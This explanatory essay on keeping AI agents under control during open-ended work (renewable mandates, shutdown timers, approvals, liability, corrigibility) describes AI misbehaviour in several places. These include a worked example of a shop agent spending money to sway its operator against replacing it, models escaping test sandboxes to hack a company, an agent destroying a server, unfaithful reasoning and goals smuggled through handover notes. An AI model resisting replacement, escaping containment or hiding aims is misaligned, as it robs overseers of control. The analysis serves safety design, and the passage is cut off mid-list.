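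A commenter on Christiano's side replied that if Soares meant only this, it would be simpler to show people agents achieving goals and point out that such agents will become more common and competent. The defender said this was almost exactly the pitch they already gave. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about whether operators would keep their control.

The case for control rested on how people built agents in 2023. Engineers wrote the prompts and the harness, understood why they worked, and could read the agent's intermediate goals in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The commenter compared the model to a short-sighted employee whom a manager with longer-term concerns keeps redirecting.

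The same commenter said this would stop being reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from heavy reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, because engineers could no longer count on knowing what the agent was aiming for. Another participant thought developers would probably train agents this way, since anyone who did would gain a visible advantage and others would follow. The defender of Soares was already studying what happens when a model's written reasoning stops being faithful, for example when it uses euphemisms to think about its own misalignment. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for agents, so the assurance that seemed reasonable in 2023 is weaker now.

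In his review of So8res's post, Byrnes suggested that control might last if developers shaped an AI's desire for a distant outcome so that turning on its supervisors never looked attractive. They could perhaps do this by training it on people's judgments of its methods as it worked, as in the hourly reviews. He thinks the idea is sound in principle but doubts that it will be practical.

On a bounded task, control has to last only until the task is finished. The shop's operator, though, may not order the agent to close the shop until year six, after several changes of model and thousands of pages of notes. An operator who has only ever asked for profit will never have seen the agent give it up. To check sooner, the operator could have the agent sell everything at cost for one week each quarter, which would sacrifice $2,800 a year, or about 8% of the shop's profit. That would test whether the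 agent still sets prices as instructed, but an agent that gives up a week's profit might still not close the shop when told to.

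## The view that indefinite work can run on short, renewable mandates

Some people would give each AI agent that runs a shop a *renewable mandate*, which expires at a set time unless the operator confirms it again. The shop can then stay open indefinitely even though each agent's job has an end date, much as a hospital stays open while its nurses work shifts. Under a single open-ended mandate, an operator may wait six years to see how the agent behaves when its work ends. Under weekly mandates, the operator sees this every week. However, an agent that expects to resume within hours gives up little by stopping, so its behavior may not show how it would act if it expected to stop for good.

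### Services in place of a lasting agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get nearly everything they want from very capable AI by using *services* instead of building a lasting agent. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

Drexler uses one of Bostrom's theses to limit the other. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a goal as small as translating one sentence. Self-preservation and acquiring resources help with goals that reach into the indefinite future, but not with translating a sentence. A translation system that pursued them would waste effort, and developers optimising it for speed and cost would tend to train that behaviour out. Drexler thinks this holds even when people apply such systems to "broad problems that are themselves long-term".

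The long-term problem becomes a series of smaller jobs, each of which can finish. Someone has to ask users what they want, choose and set up the systems, supply resources, check quality and install upgrades. In the online shop, one system might forecast next week's demand, another suggest prices and a third check last week's accounts. The operator would decide what to do with the results. Drexler expects people to keep making the strategic decisions, because these rarely need a machine's speed, so people have time to judge the advice.

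According to the whole-system argument, a shop built from services might still behave as though it wanted to survive. Drexler accepts that large systems have such tendencies. The world economy, for example, acquires resources and improves its technology although nobody is in charge. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the word for a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will.

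Running a business is also the kind of job Drexler warns about. He imagines a learning system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. "Keep this shop profitable" is a much milder instruction, but it is open-ended in the same way. Splitting up the work therefore helps only if no single service receives that instruction. If the operator appoints one agent to direct all the others and tells it to keep the shop profitable, the operator has recreated the lasting agent, now with other agents working under it.

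Drexler thought that essentially all practical tasks either have natural bounds or can be given them. Some tasks, such as translating a book, end on their own. Companies now give agents entire jobs that don't, such as running a shop, so someone has to set bounds on them deliberately.

### Orders that an agent can finish

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, made a similar distinction between two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's. A task-based AGI carries out short-term goals that its users choose, while a "Sovereign" makes its own long-term plans and runs without a fixed end.

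A companion article, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, adds that a bounded amount of effort must be enough to complete the task, so that more effort doesn't keep improving the result. A deadline doesn't guarantee this. If the task is "Earn as much as possible by Sunday", the agent could always send customers one more email before midnight. "Earn $700 by Sunday" comes closer, because the shop makes that much in an ordinary week and extra effort gains nothing once the agent has it.

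Arbital gives several reasons why such a system might be safer than a Sovereign. It can ask its user about anything unclear, before or during the task. Its makers can limit its power to what the task requires. They also need to describe only what counts as doing this one task safely, rather than everything that humans value. The article still rates the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that users will be continually tempted to misuse a system that is both obedient and powerful.

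A commenter objected that a human would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. They suggested a system that consults a human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what instruction the human would have given. The reply was that a cautious system could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of burrito-making in the long run, and that such a system was probably much easier to build.

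An agent that renews its own mandate because the operator would probably have agreed has an indefinite mandate, which defeats the purpose of renewals. The more practical answer to the objection is to ask the operator less often, by having them approve a week of work at a time.

### Continuous work from repeated short decisions

Engineers have long run continuous processes by planning only a short way ahead. With a *rolling horizon*, a controller plans for a fixed period ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new situation. Every Monday, a shop could plan its stock and prices for the next four weeks, then follow that plan for one week before replacing it. No plan would need to cover more than four weeks, however long the shop stayed open.

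Lazic, Lu and colleagues used this method to set the fans and water valves on the server floor of a large data centre (*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, 2018). Their controller predicted how sequences of settings would affect temperature and air pressure, and chose the best sequence. It applied only the first setting, then recalculated 30 seconds later. Replanning each time let it correct its prediction errors and respond to changes, such as the servers giving off more heat.

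A better-known system came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind the same year. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect future energy use, and the system chose the actions that would use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. A local controller checked those actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. At one decision every five minutes, the system would make about 105,000 decisions a year.

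The system used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline when it launched, and about 30% less nine months later. The 40% figure often cited for Google's cooling work comes from Google (2016), before the system was autonomous. The earlier version only made recommendations, which staff carried out by hand. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that savings reported for such systems aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other sites would save.

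Later trials had a better comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a system with a similar core algorithm at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controller, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other building. The cooling plants and rule-based controllers differed from those in the earlier work, so the smaller savings don't show that the 30% figure was wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments rather than evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

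Controlling a building's cooling can go on indefinitely without any single decision looking far ahead. The system used in the trials predicted energy use over a fixed period, partly because building managers found this easier to understand than gradually discounting the future. But the researchers left out one decision, the order in which the large refrigeration units switch on and off. Staff could change that order only every few weeks, so choosing it well meant predicting weeks ahead. Ordering Christmas stock for the shop similarly requires looking further ahead.

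The DeepMind system also lacked the most important feature of a renewable mandate, because it kept running until somebody took it out of AI control. It would have carried on cooling even if staff had stopped paying attention. Nobody had to approve each five-minute decision, and the autonomous version exists because staff had complained that carrying out the earlier system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

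### How a renewable mandate works

Ordinary access lasts until somebody revokes it, so if the shop's operator falls ill or loses interest, the agent keeps trading. Under a renewable mandate, the agent stops when the current term ends unless somebody renews it.

The agent's instructions should include the expiry date so that it can plan its week, but the harness has to enforce that date. Otherwise the agent could keep working because it lost track of the date or found a reason to carry on. The budget needs the same kind of enforcement, and a payment card with a $1,500 limit is more dependable than an instruction not to spend more than that. Each login can be a temporary key that stops working when the term ends.

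Anything the agent has set in motion also has to end when its mandate expires. Suppose the agent sets up a standing order for phone cases on Tuesday and its access ends the following Monday. If the order doesn't end too, boxes will keep arriving at a shop that nobody is running. Advertising campaigns, scheduled programs and any helper agents need the same end date.

The operator reviews each term before deciding whether to renew the mandate, change it, shorten it or let it lapse. They should get the profit figure from the bank statement and the complaints from the customer inbox, because an agent that wants another term has a motive to write a flattering report on its own work.

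The harness starts the next term with a fresh agent, in a new conversation containing only the new mandate and a handover note from the previous agent. Drexler suggested something similar to stop AI systems from colluding, since a copy with no memory of earlier problems can't keep a bargain made while solving them.

Starting a new copy of the model for each mandate clears the old conversation but doesn't change the model's training. If training has left the model with a tendency to favor high sales, every new copy will have it too. The operator could use a different developer's model for some mandates, or have one review the accounts, but that would help only if the models didn't share the fault.

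### OpenAI's shutdown timer

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a version of this design. It allows a model to act on its own only within an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which sets the smaller goals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. The model may not go outside this scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

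OpenAI suggested recording each scope in a form that software can check and enforce. The sample record has fields for the allowed tools, a time limit, the maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and other details. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings.

Every scope must set a latest time, a "shutdown timer", after which the model "ceases actions until a new scope is confirmed". If the model delegates work, its sub-agents, any third parties, and their own sub-agents must keep to the same scope and respect later changes, including an order to stop.

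This is very close to a renewable mandate, but the rule sets no maximum term. A developer could satisfy its wording with a ten-year timer, which for most shops would be no different from an indefinite mandate.

The timer and the record come from the 27 October 2025 edition. OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including in October 2026, so they may not be part of its current rules. The changelog that Mowshowitz quotes shows that a related rule, on controlling and communicating side effects, moved from root level, where no operator or user could override it, to user level, where they can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz was sad about the change, but reports the assessment of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

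Under the side-effects rule in the 2025 edition, models had to prefer easily reversible actions and prepare for a sudden shutdown. That preparation matters a good deal for an agent whose term ends every week. An operator who relies on it should now write it into the mandate.

### A one-week mandate for the shop

The following mandate would give an agent a week in charge of the online shop. The amounts are illustrative.

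1. Run the shop from 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027 until 09:00 on Monday 18 January 2027. Stop earlier if the operator tells you to.
2. Aim for a profit of $700 after costs. Do not take extra risks to earn more, and do not break any limit below to make up a shortfall.
3. Spend at most $1,500 on stock and $150 on advertising. Unspent money does not carry over to another term.
4. Use only the shop's admin page, the supplier's order form, the advertising account, the customer inbox and the notes file. Do not open accounts, borrow money or start other agents.
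5. Ask the operator before you change a price by more than 10%, place an order above $400 or do anything you cannot undo. If you get no answer, do not do it.
6. Make no commitment that lasts beyond the term, except to ship what customers have bought and to receive stock due by 25 January. If the shop needs a longer commitment, describe it in your report and let the operator decide.
7. From 09:00 on Sunday, order no more stock and start no new advertising. Use the last day to finish or cancel open work.
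8. By 17:00 on Sunday, send the operator one page on sales, costs, complaints, the week's worst problem and any reason not to renew. In the notes file, list deliveries due, customers waiting for an answer, and what you tried and how it went. Leave no goals or instructions for the next agent.
9. Only the operator or the named deputy can renew this mandate, by issuing a new one with new dates and a new budget. Do not treat silence as consent, and do not ask for renewal more than once.
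10. If neither has issued a new mandate by 09:00 on Monday, stop work. The shop's software will cancel your logins, pause the advertising and close the shop to new orders. The warehouse will ship the orders that customers have paid for. The software will alert the operator and the deputy, and after seven days without a reply it will refund every order still unshipped. The operator pays for the website separately, so it will stay up with a notice that the shop is closed.

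The software in the last clause follows fixed rules and makes no plans. The DeepMind system had a similar fallback. When staff switched off AI control, the data centre went back to its ordinary on-site rules, because the servers still needed cooling. A shop can close instead, which is cheaper. If the operator forgets to renew the mandate, each day the shop stays closed costs about $100. An agent that runs a hospital's power supply would need a much better fallback before anyone could let its mandate lapse.

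### Renewals that nobody reads

A weekly mandate needs 52 renewals a year. Most weeks will go well, so after a few months the operator may be clicking "renew" without opening the report. In 2025, OpenAI gave a similar warning about scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything. Longer terms would require fewer renewals, but more could go wrong between them.

The operator can make it harder to renew a mandate without thinking. The renewal form might require the operator to copy last week's profit from the bank statement and enter next week's budget in a blank field. This takes time that a competitor might not spend.

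An operator who renews the mandate without reading the report keeps some of the protection, since the spending limit still applies and the shop still closes if they disappear. But they lose the chance to notice slow changes. If the agent raised prices by 1% a week, no single report would look alarming and no change would come near the 10% that requires permission, but after a year prices would be about 68% higher. A careful operator could also miss this if they compared each week only with the one before, so the review should include figures from a year ago as well.

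Some operators will write a small program that clicks the button for them. At that point, the shop has an indefinite mandate again.

### Work that the deadline interrupts

A term can run out when the agent has paid a supplier but not confirmed the delivery address, or has moved only half the product pages to a new website. For work that might stop abruptly, OpenAI's 2025 edition suggested that the model back things up before an irreversible step, try the step in a dry run where possible, and record what it has done and how to reverse it. These precautions are useful even without a time limit, because software can crash during a task.

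The quiet Sunday in the sample mandate is a further precaution. Any extra time should have a fixed length, and the agent should have powers only to close things down during it. If the agent could stay until it had finished whatever was open, an agent that wanted to continue would have a reason always to have something open.

Some work can't fit into a week, such as an experiment that a research agent starts and that takes six weeks to run. The experiment can continue as long as it has its own budget and end date, while a series of agents check on it. An agent working in September can recommend an order for Christmas stock, but the operator has to make the commitment. Each agent's task stays short because a person makes the longer-term decisions, much as Drexler proposed, so the arrangement relies on that person making them well.

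### What the next agent knows

A new agent doesn't know that the supplier is always late in February or that one customer returns everything. If each agent had to relearn such things, the shop would repeat the same mistakes every week.

Drexler points out that AI developers already separate learning from the individual system that acts, by pooling experience from many copies and using it to improve later ones. In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues likewise retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, which grew by about 10,000 examples a month. The AI handed the plant over to the old controller every other day, and its savings still grew over the trial, although the researchers say that software fixes and cooler weather may also explain this. Successive agents running the shop can learn from its sales records in the same way, and the handover note can cover what the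 records leave out.

But notes can carry aims as well as facts. A note that the supplier is late in February is harmless, but "Don't let the operator cut the advertising budget" would pass one agent's objective to the next, and after twenty renewals perhaps nobody would remember where it came from. Zhang's research agent ran for a month on at most 5,000 characters of memory, about two pages. An operator could read a note of that length at every renewal and delete anything that looked like a goal. A longer note would preserve more of what each agent had learned, but the operator would be less likely to read it, and the weekly agents would become more like a single agent running indefinitely.

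## Whether bounded tasks can compete commercially

An operator who reads a report every week and approves every large order spends time on both. A competitor who does neither can react faster and perhaps charge less. If that advantage is large, even operators who think weekly mandates are safer may stop using them.

### Why an agent that waits might lose

Gwern Branwen made an early version of this argument in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to the proposal that people should build only *tool AIs*, which provide information and leave every action to a human. He expected *agent AIs*, which act for themselves, to outcompete tool AIs for two reasons. First, people want results more than advice. Second, acting makes a system better at learning and thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem.

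Waiting for human approval slows a job by a larger factor as agents get faster. Suppose an agent needs 100 minutes to do a job and stops ten times for an approval that takes half an hour to arrive. The job takes 400 minutes, four times as long as it would without the stops. An agent ten times as fast would need only 10 minutes for the work, but the job would take 310 minutes with the same approvals, or 31 times as long.

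Branwen was criticizing systems that never act, though, and an agent with a one-week mandate acts all week. It can change a price, see what sells and learn from the result. It falls behind an unrestricted rival when it has to stop and ask, or when its limits rule out a useful experiment. If the shop's agent needs permission to change a price by more than 10%, it can't find out by itself what a 20% discount would do. The end date alone is a much smaller disadvantage.

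Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power. Natural selection needs variation, some way for traits to carry over to the next generation, and differences in how well the variants spread, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions.

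Suppose some shop owners give their AI agents weekly mandates and others let theirs run indefinitely. If the second group earns more, it will expand and other owners will copy its methods. After a few years, most shops might have agents with no end date, without anyone having intended that outcome.

How fast this happens depends on what the safeguard costs. A safeguard that takes 2% of profit could survive for a long time among shops whose profits differ by half for other reasons, such as what they sell, but one that takes 30% probably couldn't. Buyers can also select for obedience, as sheepdog breeders have, if they can tell which agents are obedient. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is fixed either, and suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

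### The case that foresight pays little

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people using short-term AI could hold their own against long-term AI. They imagined two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. They doubted that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

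They used the term "short-term goals" for work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A long-term goal requires a strategy, such as a plan to raise a company's value over ten years, which nobody can assess with confidence until the company has carried it out. They accepted that AI with long-term goals might one day exist. But they argued that for humans to lose control to it, it would have to be the only powerful kind of AI in several important fields. A company that used only short-term AI would then face a "severe competitive disadvantage", which they thought unlikely.

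Their main reason was that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does better than the seasonal average. Similarly, a clever agent might forecast next week's sales of phone cases far better than the shop's owner could, but both would mostly be guessing about sales in five years. Barak and Edelman therefore expected AI to have a "sweet spot", a planning horizon that isn't too long, where its skill helps most.

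They also cited the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leading a company, they argued, companies would hire leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, because the test compares young men with one another. An AI that had read every order and email in a company's history would have an advantage that the test doesn't measure.

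Barak and Edelman also doubted that a sensible board would blindly trust an AI chief executive. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers can later check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive's best plan might have no such explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through thousands of possible replies. The company would benefit only if it kept following the plan. Barak and Edelman added that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so a powerful system could often justify its proposals to a simpler checker.

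Long tasks are also hard to train for. If a system receives a reward only at the end, and each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, it reaches the reward 37% of the time on a 100-step task and about once in 23,000 attempts on a 1,000-step task. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now rely on it heavily to train agents, so this part of the case has held up least well.

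A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that beats humans, whereas the authors have to rule out all of them. Another pointed out that scientists and engineers often plan far ahead, while executives worry about the next quarter. A footnote in the essay contains an awkward example from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything.

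The real world is less predictable than chess, so human executives may stay useful to AIs for longer than human chess partners did. But Branwen's argument and the essay's partly concern different advantages. Branwen thinks waiting for people loses a lot, while the essay argues that looking ten years ahead gains little. Both can be right, because an agent that plans only four weeks ahead could still beat an equally short-sighted rival that has to wait for its owner.

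Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to doubt that competition will quickly push people out. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. A shop gains nothing from an unsupervised agent until its owner has connected the accounts and learned what the agent gets wrong. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. As long as that gap lasts, companies have a commercial reason to give agents work in pieces that somebody can check.

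### Always-on agents on sale

Companies were already offering agents with indefinite tasks in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents for teams that keep working in the cloud when the staff are not working. Meta released Muse, a free personal agent, in September. *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* (Wright, 2026) reports that Muse quickly rose to the top of an App Store list.

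On 29 September, three weeks after Muse, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT that each have their own computer in the cloud. The user gives the agent a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. It might watch the household's internet bill for price rises or look for flats within a budget. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to a "high agency engineer".

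A personal Dot at first required a subscription of at least $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, attributes the earlier restriction to the cost of computing. By then OpenAI had begun sending some tasks to cheaper models, and it says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Muse is still cheaper than Dots. Radochia (2026), in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, never used more than half of Muse's free weekly allowance and preferred Muse for now, partly because of the price.

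We can't tell much from these prices about whether always-on agents are worth what they cost to run. OpenAI didn't count Dots towards subscribers' usage limits in the first month. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it is also letting large companies try them at no extra cost until 13 January. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. OpenAI can therefore afford to charge less than cost for a while, and Meta can give Muse away, but a small shop that relies on its own profits can't do the same.

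People seem to like agents that act without being asked. Ortiz, a reporter, had been one of the biggest sceptics because she had rarely found an agent useful. Then she set up a Dot on her phone, gave it no further instructions and was amazed by what it noticed. This is one person's experience, but an agent that waits for instructions can't offer that kind of convenience.

The products still require approval for some actions. A Dot can fill a basket, but the user has to approve every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The payment feature shows the shop, the items, the total and the card, then asks for a fingerprint or face scan. When a Dot does background research on its own initiative, it uses tools that can read but not change anything. Users can write rules that block particular actions or require approval for them,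 and they have to do sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, themselves (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

People like repeated requests for permission less when the stakes seem low. ChatGPT's health feature lets people connect medical and fitness records, and more than 70% of its users had chosen to let ChatGPT consult them without asking each time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI cited this figure in September when it changed the default for new connections to allow low-risk actions without asking. ChatGPT still asks before doing something sensitive, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

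The figure comes from the company that wanted to change the default, and it covers reading data rather than spending money. Radochia let Muse plan a drive to Florida and choose hotels, but wouldn't yet trust it to complete the bookings. The two cases suggest that users want fewer interruptions but still want to be consulted before an agent does anything expensive.

### Work that companies still hand out in pieces

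OpenAI gives its own research agents a lot of bounded work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

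When an agent succeeds at only 46% of tasks, each result is worth checking before the next task starts. Suppose a project needs five such tasks, each depending on the one before, and nobody checks the work until the end. If the tasks succeed independently, the whole project succeeds about 2% of the time. That rises to 31% if each task succeeds 79% of the time, and to 77% if each succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better, but a person who checks after each task can catch the mistakes it misses.

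By the same arithmetic, the advantage of bounded tasks may not last. The success rate doubled in seven months. If it keeps rising, each check will find fewer problems, and companies will be tempted to hand agents the whole project at once.

For now, OpenAI's researchers seem to use AI heavily even though the work they give it is bounded. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or 24 times what the online shop earns. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but the figure suggests that a company can find AI very useful while its staff decide what to assign.

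Some companies that buy agents accept limits on what the agent does but set no date for it to stop. OpenAI also sells Presence, which sets up such agents for large companies. Each deployment starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing problems, and the agent takes approved actions and passes difficult cases to people. Each billing problem is a bounded task, but the job of resolving them has no end.

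### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent running the online shop asks its operator for approval twenty times a week, and each request takes ten minutes to check. If the operator's time is worth $60 an hour, those 200 minutes cost $200 a week.

Now suppose the checks would prevent a mistake that costs the operator $30,000 and that has a 1% chance of happening each week without them. The expected saving is $300 a week, so the checks are worth making. If the chance is only 0.3%, the expected saving is $90 and they aren't. The break-even chance is two-thirds of 1% a week, or about one such mistake every three years.

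The numbers are illustrative, but losses on this scale can happen. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger reported losing more than $10,000 after asking OpenAI's coding agent to restart a server. If the shop could lose at most $10,000, the checks would save money only when the weekly chance of disaster was above 2%.

Real checks are also less effective than this calculation assumes. An operator who misses a third of the mistakes saves $200 instead of $300 in the riskier case and only breaks even. Delay has a cost too. If the shop loses $5 in sales each time the agent waits for an answer, the twenty requests cost another $100 a week, which uses up the whole gain.

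The operator can do better by checking only the riskiest requests. Perhaps five of the twenty, such as changes to the payment system, account for 80% of the expected loss. Checking those five would cost $50 a week and avoid $72 in expected losses even when the chance of disaster is 0.3%, whereas checking all twenty would lose money.

Firm limits can replace many of the remaining checks. The one-week mandate let the agent spend at most $1,650 on stock and advertising. If the payment card enforces that limit, a 1% chance of wasting the whole amount costs the operator an average of $16.50 a week, so there's little point in spending hours approving purchases. But a spending limit doesn't prevent harms that involve no spending, such as the agent leaking customers' addresses.

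### Losses that fall on other people

A leak like that mostly hurts the customers, and the operator doesn't count their losses. Suppose the disaster has a 0.3% chance of happening each week and would cost the operator $30,000 and the customers another $40,000. Preventing it is worth $210 a week in total, slightly more than the $200 that the checks cost. But only $90 of that benefit goes to the operator, so it will save money by skipping the checks.

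The people harmed may not be customers. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environments where the company was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wright suggests that the cuddly look of Dots is partly an attempt to repair the damage such incidents did to the reputation of OpenAI's agents. A well-known company therefore bears some of the harm through its reputation, but a small company that few people have heard of has less to lose.

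*Liability* would make the operator pay for the harm. If the customers could recover their $40,000, the checks would save the operator $210 a week and be worth making. Liability works only if the customers can find out which shop leaked their details and the shop can pay. A company with $20,000 in the bank can lose no more than that, so it has no financial reason to prevent the rest of the damage. An operator who wrongly thinks the risk is 0.1% will also do too little, even if the law is perfect.

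Insurance can help with both problems. An insurer that covers ten thousand shops can estimate the chance of a leak better than the owner of one shop, and can pay when that owner can't. For covering customers' losses, it could charge shops that make the checks up to $120 a week less. The full discount plus $90 of avoided losses would be enough to justify the operator spending $200 on the checks. But careless shops might go without insurance, so the law might have to require it.

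A law could also require the safeguard directly, for example by making every agent's access expire unless a person renews it. Careful operators would then no longer lose business to careless ones under the same law, which answers much of Hendrycks's worry. However, a uniform rule would place the same burden on low-risk shops, and rivals abroad might escape it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform. If they are right that organisations change slowly, legislators may have time to work out such rules before most businesses depend on unsupervised agents.

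Some harms are too large for any operator or insurer to pay for. A shop agent is unlikely to cause one, but an agent that runs a power grid might. Compensation wouldn't be enough in that case, so the law would have to focus on what operators do beforehand.

### Approvals, expiry dates and limits on scope

Customers could reject frequent approvals but accept expiry dates, or accept both but reject limits on what an agent may do. Of the three, the evidence is strongest against frequent approvals. They cost the shop $200 a week, or 29% of its $700 profit, and waiting for them holds up more work as agents get faster. The health users' choices are further evidence against them. But OpenAI has kept approval for every purchase even as Dots became available on a much cheaper plan, so customers seem willing to tolerate approvals for the actions that worry them.

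Expiry dates are much cheaper. A ten-minute renewal costs the operator $10 a week. If the operator forgets one week in fifty and the shop stays closed for a day, that adds another $2 a week on average, bringing the total to less than 2% of profit. A thorough review would take longer, but even an hour would cost far less than the twenty approvals.

The right term length depends on what the agent does. Suppose each renewal takes ten minutes of somebody's time, worth $10. A Dot that saves a household $5 a week by watching its internet bill isn't worth renewing every week, but renewing it once a year would cost $10 and preserve $260 of savings.

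There is hardly any direct evidence on whether customers would accept expiry dates, because the best-known products don't seem to offer them. OpenAI's launch notes for Dots don't mention one. Users can remove tasks they no longer need, but somebody has to remember a task to end it. The subscription is monthly but normally renews until the user cancels. Sellers have little reason to change this, since a forgotten agent may still bring in $20 a month, so the absence of expiry dates doesn't show that buyers have rejected them.

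Companies, at least, already buy agents with limited scope. Presence gives an agent one job, and workspace agents operate within permissions that the organisation sets. OpenAI initially left Dots off by default for its largest customers, so an administrator had to allow them. By 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described them as on by default for those customers, which weakens that limit.

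Competition in the consumer market seems to push agents towards wider scope. Between late October and early December, OpenAI let Dots text their users, pay for purchases, use health records and sign in to websites with saved passwords, and it plans to give them their own email addresses. Other businesses can still refuse to deal with an agent. *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess* (Bode, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse from buying on its site. Muse became popular anyway, although it's hard to know how much being free contributed.

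## Whether an agent has reason to keep its mandate

Suppose an operator asks the shop agent, which usually earns the online shop $100 a day, to run it for a year. On day 30 the operator may replace the agent with a successor that would earn $80 a day, perhaps because the operator finds the successor easier to supervise. The agent learns of the plan and could influence the decision by spending $500 of the shop's money, for example on a discount campaign that makes sales look healthier than they are. Whether the agent has any reason to do this depends on which of three objectives it has, all consistent with the instruction to keep the shop profitable.

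Objective A is the shop's total profit, whoever earns it. Replacement would cost the shop $20 a day for the remaining 335 days, or $6,700, so spending the $500 to avoid it raises total profit by $6,200. The agent would also have reason to carry on after day 30 if it still had a working password, because later profit would still count toward its objective.

Objective B is the profit the agent itself earns while it has authority to run the shop. Once that authority ends on day 30, no further profit counts, so the agent has no reason to carry on. Before day 30, however, it stands to lose the $33,500 it would have earned over the rest of the year ($100 × 335). The successor's $80 a day does not reduce that loss.

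Objective C is to serve the mandate well for as long as it stands, without caring how long that is. An agent with this objective has nothing to gain or lose from the decision, so spending $500 to influence it would just be bad service.

| | A: total shop profit | B: profit while authorised | C: good service for any length of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor would earn $80 a day | Loses $6,700 | Loses $33,500 | Loses nothing |
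| Successor would earn $120 a day | Gains $6,700 | Loses $33,500 | Loses nothing |
| Operator would close the shop | Loses $33,500 | Loses $33,500 | Loses nothing |
| Reason to carry on afterwards | Yes | No | No |

Changing objective A to B, by making it conditional on the operator's permission, removes the agent's reason to disobey the order but makes its reason to prevent the order five times as strong. If the $500 only improved the agent's chance of staying, it would be worth spending under A if the chance rose by about 7.5 percentage points, but under B a rise of 1.5 points would be enough. Objective B also gives the agent a motive to keep out a successor that would do the job better.

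An agent with objective B gives up its aim when its mandate is withdrawn, as a revocable objective requires, but until then it treats withdrawal as a loss to prevent. In this example the year limits that loss, but an indefinite task has no such limit.

### Paying an agent to stop

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a formal problem. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

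1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
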